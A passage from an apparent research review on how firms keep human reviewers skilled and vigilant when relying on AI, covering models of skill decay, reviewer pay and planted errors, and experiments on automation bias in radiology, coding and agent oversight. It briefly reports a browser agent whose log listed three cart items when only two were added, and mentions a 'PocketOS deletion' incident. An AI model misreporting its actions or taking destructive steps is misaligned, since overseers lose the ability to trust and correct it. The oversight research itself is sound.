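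The firm's starting skill must equal the required level divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. If training took eight periods instead of four, the firm would need to start with a skill level of 2.09.

Under the detection formula, a firm that needs to catch at least 50% of errors in all four periods would have to catch about 60% at the start. If it starts at 50%, it will catch only 41% by the fourth period.

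The firm needs less if trainees are already partway through a course, if it can hire qualified help sooner, or if working without the AI restores people's skill. The last seems likely for many office jobs. A claims handler who goes back to reading files unaided may well improve within days, and then the 1.372 overstates the problem. A firm can test how quickly this happens by switching the AI off for a week.

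### The price of a minimum standard

A firm that minimises its expected cost gives little weight to rare failures. A detection floor instead requires the firm to be able to catch a set share of errors whenever the checker fails, however unlikely that is. Regulators already impose something similar on pilots and reactor operators, though mainly by requiring a minimum amount of recent practice.

Gan and Gan calculate the cost of a 50% skill floor for firms that all start with the same skill level. The floor adds no cost for firms with the weakest or middle checker, because they already keep enough skill to meet it. For firms with the best checker, it adds 0.106 per period to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%.

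Meeting the floor adds fairly little to the firm's cost. Moving from the middle checker to the best one cuts that cost from 1.203 to 0.701, and meeting the floor brings it back up to 0.807, so the firm keeps about four-fifths of the saving. Higher floors cost more. Catching 90% of errors unaided takes a skill level of 8.31, about 3.4 times the level held by the firm with the middle checker.

With a floor, the firm also doesn't have to estimate how often its AI will fail, which it can't do for rare failures from a few years of records. But someone has to choose the percentage, and nothing in the model shows that 50% is right.

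Firms will fall further below any floor if other people bear the harm. With the middle checker, a firm that bears all the damage from its errors keeps a skill level of 2.46 and would catch 50% of errors when the checker first fails. A firm that bears only 30% of the damage keeps a skill level of 0.57 and would catch 23%.

A firm can catch more errors during a failure, without more skilled reviewers, by accepting more false alarms. If reviewers reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the firm with the best checker catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, up from 21.5%. Suppose the firm handles 1,000 software changes during the failure and 20 of them are faulty. The reviewers would catch about ten faults instead of four, but they would also hold up 196 sound changes instead of 49, or roughly 25 extra delays for each extra fault caught. That is probably worthwhile for software that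 runs a payment system, but not for a tool that reformats internal reports.

A firm can estimate most of these quantities by giving staff the same kind of cases with and without the checker, including planted errors, but the estimates will be rough. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures skill with a standard error of about 0.8. In their illustration, the firm with the middle checker loses 0.37 per period if it stops training, so one such test would not detect the loss.

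### Whom a firm keeps in practice

Simrita Singh, Naireet Ghosh and Tinglong Dai distinguish two kinds of improvement that people usually lump together as "better AI". Capability is the share of tasks the AI completes correctly when it is working. Reliability is how often it works at all. For example, a new version of a coding assistant might write better code but have just as many outages. They count silent errors against capability, since nobody knows to take over.

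*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a two-period model of workers who are less skilled at a task than the AI. The firm chooses their engagement, meaning how much of the work goes through them instead of the AI alone. Engagement lowers output while the AI is working, because the worker is slower or less accurate. When the AI fails, output equals the worker's own skill. The firm therefore gives up some output today to have a more skilled worker if the AI fails later.

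If workers can't leave, the firm picks a target level of skill and engages each person just enough to reach it. The least skilled get the most engagement because they have the most to learn and their wages rise less as they learn. People whose skill would still be above the target after fading get none.

In one illustration, the AI fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second, and completes half of its tasks correctly at the start. The target skill is then about 0.25, half the AI's level. The firm fully engages everyone whose starting skill is below about 0.22 and nobody whose starting skill is above 0.29.

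These failure rates are far higher than most firms would tolerate, and the result is sensitive to them. If the second-period rate is 20% instead of 35%, the same formula gives a target close to zero. The firm then keeps nobody's skills up, because it would have to pay skilled workers more every month but would need their skill only when the AI is down. Greater AI capability makes no difference to this firm, because people must do the same work during an outage however capable the AI is.

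When workers can move to a rival that pays the same, they prefer the job that builds more skill. A firm may therefore keep workers in practice to attract them, whether or not it expects an AI failure. It has more reason to do this for its more skilled workers, who are nearly as good as the AI. Having them do the work reduces output only slightly, and additional skill raises their future wages more than it would for less skilled workers. A firm that would otherwise concentrate practice on its least skilled workers may therefore concentrate it on its most skilled.

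Capability also starts to matter in this case, because a more capable AI gives workers more to learn and so raises engagement. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, which in one example peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Mobility doesn't always help, though. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less than they would if workers couldn't leave, because they will lose some of the skill they pay for.

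The reversal may matter less than it appears for a firm planning a fallback. The model gives every worker a separate task load to cover when the AI fails, so a weak worker produces weak output on those tasks. In a real claims department, ten experienced people could take the urgent cases while the other cases wait. A firm like that has reason to keep its best people practising even if nobody ever resigns.

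### The share of work people must keep doing

Singh and colleagues also derive how much engagement it takes to stop skill from declining. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) examines whether liability clauses can show customers that a provider has kept its fallback skill. It uses the same formula to calculate the engagement needed in particular occupations.

Let h be the share of work that people stay engaged in, and π the AI's failure rate. Workers learn in proportion to φhπ, because in this model they need AI failures to practise on. They lose skill in proportion to γ(1 − h), the work they leave to the AI. Skill holds steady when φhπ = γ(1 − h), which gives:

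h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If γ is 0.1 and φ is 1, people must stay engaged in 50% of the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Bauer's own figures are 75% for software development, with a failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with a failure rate of 10%. These figures imply that people forget about as fast as they learn.

| AI failure rate (π) | Share needed, forgetting a tenth as fast as learning | Share needed, forgetting as fast as learning |
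|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99.9% |

Taken literally, this means a firm with a very reliable AI must involve people in almost everything or accept that they will lose skill. But the result depends on how people learn. Singh and colleagues consider other possibilities, including one in which people learn from working alongside a functioning AI. The share then becomes γ/(φ + γ), which doesn't depend on the AI's failure rate. With γ at 0.1 and φ at 1, it is 9%.

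A firm can also give staff practice by switching the AI off one morning a week or having them solve old cases without it. So the formula is best read as a warning about firms that rely on real failures to keep their staff in practice.

If people are engaged in less than the required share of the work, their skills decline gradually. With a failure rate of 1% and people engaged in half the work, the gap between them and the AI widens by about 4.5% per period. Someone who completes 50% of tasks correctly, alongside an AI that completes 80%, would drop to 48.7% after one period. Careful review counts as engagement, as does doing the job by hand, so a 91% share need not mean giving up 91% of what the AI saves.

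### Paying people to look for rare errors

Skilled reviewers still have to make the effort to check. Paying for that effort costs more as AI errors become rarer, which Bastani and Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

A hypothetical lender can't see whether its reviewers read the files. A careful check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches any AI error, while a reviewer who just clicks "approve" catches none. The AI gets a share p of files wrong, and the lender pays a bonus R for each file that turns out to be correct.

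A careful reviewer earns R − 2 per file. One who clicks through earns (1 − p)R, because the AI is usually right anyway. Careful checking therefore pays only if R − 2 ≥ (1 − p)R, or:

R ≥ 2/p

The bonus has to be $20 if the AI makes errors on 10% of files, and $200 if it makes errors on 1%. Since a careful reviewer leaves no errors, the lender pays the bonus on every file. In Yin and colleagues' general version, a reviewer who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) of errors at a cost c(e), and chooses the effort at which R × p × q′(e) = c′(e), where R is the bonus and p is the AI's error rate. As p falls, R has to rise to keep the effort the same.

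The total rises because of the assumptions that pay depends only on whether the final answer is correct and that it can't go below zero. The reviewer therefore collects the bonus on the 99% of files that the AI got right without help.

Dropping either assumption removes the problem. The lender could pay only a flat $2 per file and charge the reviewer $200 for each missed error, but few employees would sign such a contract. Or it could pay a $200 bounty for each AI error that a reviewer corrects, which also averages $2 a file at an error rate of 1%. The bounty makes pay depend on luck and requires the lender to verify corrections, but it doesn't reward reviewers for the AI's work.

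Yin and colleagues show that even with more elaborate bonuses based on final accuracy, the required pay rises as errors become rarer, though it may rise less than with a simple bonus. With a plain bonus per correct answer, cutting the error rate p from 10% to 1% multiplies the required pay by ten. For more complicated schemes and reviewers who don't mind risk, they prove only that pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which doubles over the same range.

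One solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 5% of files contain a planted error and the bonus for finding one is $40, a reviewer who checks carefully earns an average of $2 a file, whatever the AI's own error rate. The firm has to prepare planted errors that look real, and past mistakes by the same AI work well for this.

Suppose each missed error costs the lender $10,000. The following table gives its cost per file under each arrangement, leaving out the cost of preparing planted errors:

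| AI error rate | Review, bonus for correct files | No review, expected loss | Review, bonus for planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $1,000 | $2 |
| 1% | $200 | $100 | $2 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $10 | $2 |
| 0.01% | $20,000 | $1 | $2 |

If the lender can pay only for correct files, its cheapest option costs $20 a file with the AI that errs 10% of the time and $100 with the one that errs 1% of the time, so it would prefer the worse AI. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists this choice as one response to the paradox. The preference disappears once the AI is good enough. At an error rate of 0.1%, the lender can skip review and lose only $10 a file.

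Few firms pay reviewers this way. Most reviewers get a salary, and many check carefully out of professional pride or fear of being blamed. The paradox is therefore more a reason to expect reviewers' attention to slip while their pay stays the same than a forecast that their pay will rise tenfold. Cachon, quoted in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, also recommends making checks quicker and easier. In the example, cutting the effort of a check from $2 to $1 halves the pay required under either bonus scheme.

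*Counting the Bandages* (2026) predicts instead that a better AI will save reviewers time without reducing the errors that reach customers, as long as reviewers still check its work. It assumes that they judge the AI's error rate correctly and weigh their time against the harm from errors. Suppose each minute of checking finds half of the remaining errors, and reviewers think it worthwhile to continue until 1% of files are still wrong. They will spend three minutes on each file if the AI's error rate is 8%, two minutes if it is 4% and one minute if it is 2%. Customers will see fewer errors only when the AI's own error rate falls below 1% and reviewers stop checking.

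So a firm that buys a better AI and leaves review to its staff's judgement may see little change in its final error rate, even if nobody shirks. This depends on how quickly checking finds errors, and the paper tested its prediction about checking time on AI reviewers, not on people.

### Output now, skill later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, examine what happens to ordinary output as people lose skill, even if the AI never fails. A worker with skill S uses AI for a share u of the work, and output is:

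(1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u

The first part is what the worker does alone. In the second part, a is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, bS is a contribution that depends on the user's judgement, and g accounts for people handing over the easiest tasks first. Skill drifts towards (1 − u) times the worker's full potential, so someone who uses AI for half the work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

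In one example, a worker's full potential is 1, the parameters a, b and g all equal 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year. The best choice is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output jumps from 1 to 1.11 on the first day, then declines as skill fades, dropping below 1 after about seven years and settling at 0.98. Because of the early gains, the worker is still about 1.6% better off over the whole period than without AI.

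Caosun and Aral call the lower endpoint steady-state loss. It can be a sensible choice, like spending savings early. It becomes an augmentation trap when someone else decides how much AI the worker uses and the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without the AI. This can happen if managers look less far ahead than workers, or if they ignore the value workers' skills have outside the firm.

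In the paper's illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. Under the manager's policy, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential instead of 0.86, and output would be 0.75 if the AI were then unavailable for a day. The model doesn't count that loss, so it understates the case for preserving workers' skill at firms whose AI does fail.

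*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the argument to whole organisations, where the cost is a reduced ability to adapt. In every version without apprenticeships, the savings a manager sees are more than ten times the measurable cost. The manager is reading the accounts correctly, but they omit lost adaptability, as do the accounts of Shelby's shrinking contact centre.

In Caosun and Aral's model, a job is better handed over completely to AI when the AI working alone produces more than the worker would at full potential. Their examples are data entry and routine correspondence. They put customer-service scripting among the jobs where a firm may automate fully and end up with lower output than before. These examples illustrate how the model might apply, and they did not measure any of these jobs.

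### Where the models disagree

In Gan and Gan's model, a firm keeps less human skill when its checker gets better at finding errors, because reviewers find the errors that the checker misses and a better checker leaves fewer of them. In Singh and colleagues' model of a firm with a captive workforce, a more capable AI doesn't change how much skill the firm keeps, because people only lower output while the AI works and their skill is useful only when it fails. Gan and Gan's assumption fits a loan officer who reviews a credit model's decisions, while Singh and colleagues' fits a call-centre team that takes over when the chatbot goes down.

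Gan and Gan's result has exceptions. If a firm will accept a false-alarm rate of no more than about 2.3%, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other instead, because neither finds much alone. Some tools also make expertise more valuable, for instance by pointing a specialist to evidence that a novice couldn't interpret.

The models also differ on who loses skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm with a captive workforce puts the most effort into its least-skilled people. In Caosun and Aral's model, if AI helps beginners much more than experts, beginners can come to rely on it for everything and lose all their skill, while experts keep theirs. Nobody in that model prepares for a failure, so there is no reason to limit beginners' use of AI. A firm that leaves AI use to each employee is probably closer to Caosun and Aral's model, regardless of its continuity plan.

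The models' most important disagreement about costs is over how people stay skilled. If people learn mainly from the AI's failures, a reliable AI makes it very expensive to keep them able to step in. If training works just as well, as Gan and Gan assume, a firm can pay for training instead, and the AI's reliability matters much less. Even the shared assumption that skill fades without use rests on evidence such as a colonoscopy study, which Gan and Gan note could not isolate the cause. They propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order, testing everyone without it at intervals, and randomly assigning some teams extra training. This would show how fast skill fades and whether training can replace the lost practice.

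### When to keep no human reserve

A firm can be right to keep nobody in practice. In Gan and Gan's model, the required human skill is zero if the firm can safely wait, or if the evidence that remains after a failure is good enough, for instance because a second checker still works and doesn't share the first one's fault. A lender whose credit model fails on Monday may be able to hold applications until Wednesday, and the lost business could cost less than having its loan officers practice without the model for a year. A hospital can't postpone an emergency scan.

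A reserve also can't prevent the damage when people couldn't act in time, as in the PocketOS deletion, though skilled staff can still help with the recovery.

Routine review is worthwhile only if it costs less than the errors it prevents. If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in 1% of replies and each mistake costs the shop $5, review is worth at most five cents a reply, which is too little to pay a person to do it. Even for the $10,000 loan errors, review at $2 a file stops being worthwhile once the AI errs on fewer than 1 file in 5,000.

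These calculations must include harm to people outside the firm. In Gan and Gan's illustration with long failures and the middle checker, a firm that bears less than 3.4% of the damage from its errors minimises its own costs by never training anyone, even during a failure. Customers who bear the rest of the damage would probably want the firm to keep some people in practice.

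## Experiments on people checking AI output

The economic models assume that a reviewer who makes an effort will catch some share of the AI's errors. Experimenters can measure that share by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many they correct. Many experiments test more broadly whether a person working with an AI does better than either would alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

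When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled papers used the same interface, and an AI with 73% accuracy, for two different tasks. At classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The worse results when the AI is better are a problem for firms, which often adopt an AI because it does the job better than their staff.

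Most of the AI systems in that analysis were older and weaker than today's. The same team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The pattern is much the same. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, and AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data with only small human audits.

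### Radiologists and wrong advice

Average performance can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

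| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied score on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did better.

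Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these ratings with ratings made without AI, so some of the drop could come from harder images. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a real product. The simulated AI's error rate of 30% was also very high.

A later pilot study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final test set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median share of these that readers caught fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. So they could dismiss some false alarms, but they looked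 less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

The AI alone would have caught none of those 14 cancers. A reader who saw its output caught about two in five, so biased review was better than no review, but a reader working independently caught nearly twice as many.

Experience also helps against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable with and without it.

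People can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it.

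Agarwal and colleagues find that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a shadow on the image multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance to about 31%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice, once from their own reading and once from the AI's, will multiply the odds by 16 and arrive at 64%. By their analysis, underweighting alone would still leave people better off with the AI's prediction than without it, but double counting can leave them worse off. The prediction helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

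### Reviewing code, messages and agents' work

The AI in the X-ray study dates from 2019 and gave probabilities for a fixed list of conditions. Reviewers now often must check longer, more open-ended output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build small functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

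Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the automatic checks, but often with checks that could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

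In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company did everyday tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. They could edit its plan or take over at any point. Among the attempts that finished, the person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of savings on aquarium passes. In the pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed only two.

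Doctors also missed errors when reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent without any edits. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one message containing an error.

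In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they seldom changed their own ratings after spotting a problem, so a firm that records only final decisions could miss errors its checkers had noticed.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on real laboratory experiments. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These low rates are less concerning because the agents caught many errors themselves, mostly through code and logs. The person was more useful for checking whether results made physical sense.

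These rates may reflect review in general as much as AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises older trials in which editors planted major errors in scientific papers and sent the papers to human reviewers.

| Reviewers and material | Share of errors caught or fixed |
|---|---|
| 36 programmers, AI code with silent defects | 39% |
| 20 physicians, AI drafts to patients | 25–35% |
| Experts, AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
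| 203 peer reviewers, papers with ten major errors | about a third |
| 522 peer reviewers, papers with nine major errors | 29% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the results. But a firm that expects reviewers to catch 90% of an AI's errors is expecting far more than any of these groups achieved, including those that reviewed work by people.

Checking AI output is hard partly because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the producer would already know. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) collects complaints from programmers who couldn't intuit where a bug might be because they hadn't written the code. In one early experiment, programmers with an AI assistant failed to finish their tasks more often than those with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the speed result is out of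 date, but unfamiliar code still takes time to understand.

Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can check whether a citation in an AI-drafted brief exists, but has to redo the research to find a precedent that the AI left out, because nothing in the brief points to it. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all seven errors that no AI system found were deletions.

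### Remedies and the time they take

One way to reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. The researchers also tried making people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but people disliked the most effective ones most.

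Making their own decision before seeing the AI's doesn't teach people how to combine the two. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' designs, radiologists assessed each case before they saw the AI's prediction. Across all the designs, the AI didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

Deciding first also takes as long as doing the work unaided. That may be acceptable for a mammogram, which readers in the pilot study assessed in about half a minute, but it would remove most of the AI's benefit for a software change that would take a day by hand. It takes less time to write down beforehand what conditions a correct answer must meet. For example, a programmer can note before seeing any code that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out, and then use that as a test.

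*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a similar step on AI reviewers of clinical notes. The best ordinary review design detected 8% of omissions. An AI told to list the facts in the consultation first, and given more room to reason, detected 37% with about the same rate of false alarms. These results don't show whether such a list would help human reviewers as much.

The evidence that AI explanations help is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect. Their 2026 update found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but that comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

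Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). Some said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A firm could still value the time saved, as long as it doesn't assume that faster checking catches more errors.

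Planted errors might work better, because they let a firm show reviewers what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants after three tasks how well their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Because everyone got the feedback, some of the gain may have come from practice.

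People may need to see failures regularly to stay vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

Research on visual search gives another reason to plant errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in simulated luggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Such bursts take less time than planting errors throughout the working day. With bursts, reviewers also know when they are being tested.

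Accountability can reduce errors, depending on what people are accountable for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A loan officer accountable for clearing 200 files a day instead has an incentive to check each file less carefully. Dratsch also suggests accountability as a remedy in an interview with RSNA, the radiological society that published the mammography experiment, but that experiment didn't test it.

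Rewards for detecting errors could make reviewers more attentive, and paying them for finding planted errors keeps the cost of the rewards down when real errors are rare. But inattention wasn't the programmers' only problem, because in 23 of the 71 cases they ran extra checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A bonus may lead to more of those checks unless reviewers also learn what to test.

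Spending more time on review probably helps, but each defect removed takes much more extra time when defects are rare. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, though some of the difference is time spent on the repair. Suppose five more minutes per change did let reviewers catch every defect they would otherwise miss. If one change in ten had such a defect, the firm would spend 50 extra minutes per defect removed. If only one in a hundred did, it would spend over eight hours.

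*Counting the Bandages* measured this trade-off on AI reviewers checking AI-drafted briefs. One lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. The experiment assigned 3 minutes to each lookup and 10 hours (600 minutes) to each missed error. Nine lookups took 27 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts had an error.

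### Sending people only some of the cases

Because the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading so poorly, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI help, and the rest either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments that divided the work between people and AI, though these comparisons can't show that the division was the cause.

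The savings can be large. Suppose a lender's AI assesses 1,000 applications. It is confident about 800 and wrong on 1% of those, and it is unsure about the other 200 and wrong on 15% of those. Reviewers spend five minutes on each file and catch half the errors.

| Files reviewed | Errors caught | Hours of review | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 unsure files | 15 | 17 | 1.1 |
| The 800 confident files | 4 | 67 | 16.7 |
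| All 1,000 | 19 | 83 | 4.4 |

Selective review works only while the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. If the model drifts and starts misjudging 5% of the 800 files it is confident about, a lender that reviews only the files the AI is unsure about will miss all 40 errors. This is the silent error from the credit example, so selective review also needs a random sample of confident cases.

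### When the reviewer makes a good AI worse

If an AI is better than its reviewers, their overruling it may do more harm than good. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. Physicians with access took 519 seconds per case, against 565 for those without, but this difference could be due to chance.

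That trial used GPT-4, and models have become far more capable since. This may strengthen the objection, because AI now outperforms its reviewers on more tasks. But poor results with one way of working don't mean review can't help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians get training or the AI is part of a collaborative workflow.

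Defenders of review reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves say that including people may be worthwhile in areas such as radiology and bail, even where the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors.

Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right. Of the 50 errors, 45 cost $100 each and five cost $20,000 each, for a total of $104,500. Reviewers correct 15 of the small errors and two of the large ones, but wrongly overrule 30 sound decisions at $100 each. Accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%, but the loss also falls, to $66,000. At five minutes a case and $50 an hour, the review costs about $4,200, much less than the $38,500 it saves. If the reviewers catch none of the large errors, however, the loss rises to $106,000, not counting the cost of the review.

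The reply is right about the measure, but it depends on reviewers catching the errors that matter, and the evidence on that is mixed. Experts in *EduPanel* caught larger errors more often than small ones, but serious errors aren't always conspicuous. The cancers that the commercial AI missed were rare and serious, and readers caught far fewer of them with the AI than without it. These experiments support review most strongly when a skilled person looks at the evidence separately, and much less when a less skilled person starts from the AI's answer.

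### From an hour in the laboratory to months at work

Most of these sessions lasted no more than a few hours, and the AI output contained unusually many errors. A third of the coding tasks had a silent defect, and 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions were wrong. If an office AI is wrong once in 500 cases, reviewers may go weeks without seeing an error, and the luggage experiments suggest they would miss a larger share of the errors. Participants also knew they were being studied. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that a bad result in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Most employees don't have such a strong reason to check carefully.

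A short experiment could overstate how well people check AI output at work, because it may end before their attention fades. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described paying less attention to an agent's permission requests as they became familiar. An experiment could also understate it, because workers know their customers and systems, can ask a colleague, and may face real consequences for a mistake. One of the programmers said the laboratory tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

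Studies in clinics suggest that professionals don't accept everything an AI writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), logs from 75 health professionals over about ten months show that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds a message, but that the effort of reviewing them may offset this.

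Neither study counted how many of the AI's errors people caught, and a doctor may ignore a draft because it is inconvenient rather than wrong. A firm can measure detection more directly by planting errors in ordinary work and comparing the share caught in the first month with the share caught in the sixth. A fall from 60% to 40% could easily be chance with 20 planted errors in each month, but would be unlikely to be with 200.

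## How well people work after the AI is taken away

When an AI goes down, staff have to rely on whatever skill they still have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines this skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they carried out without it.

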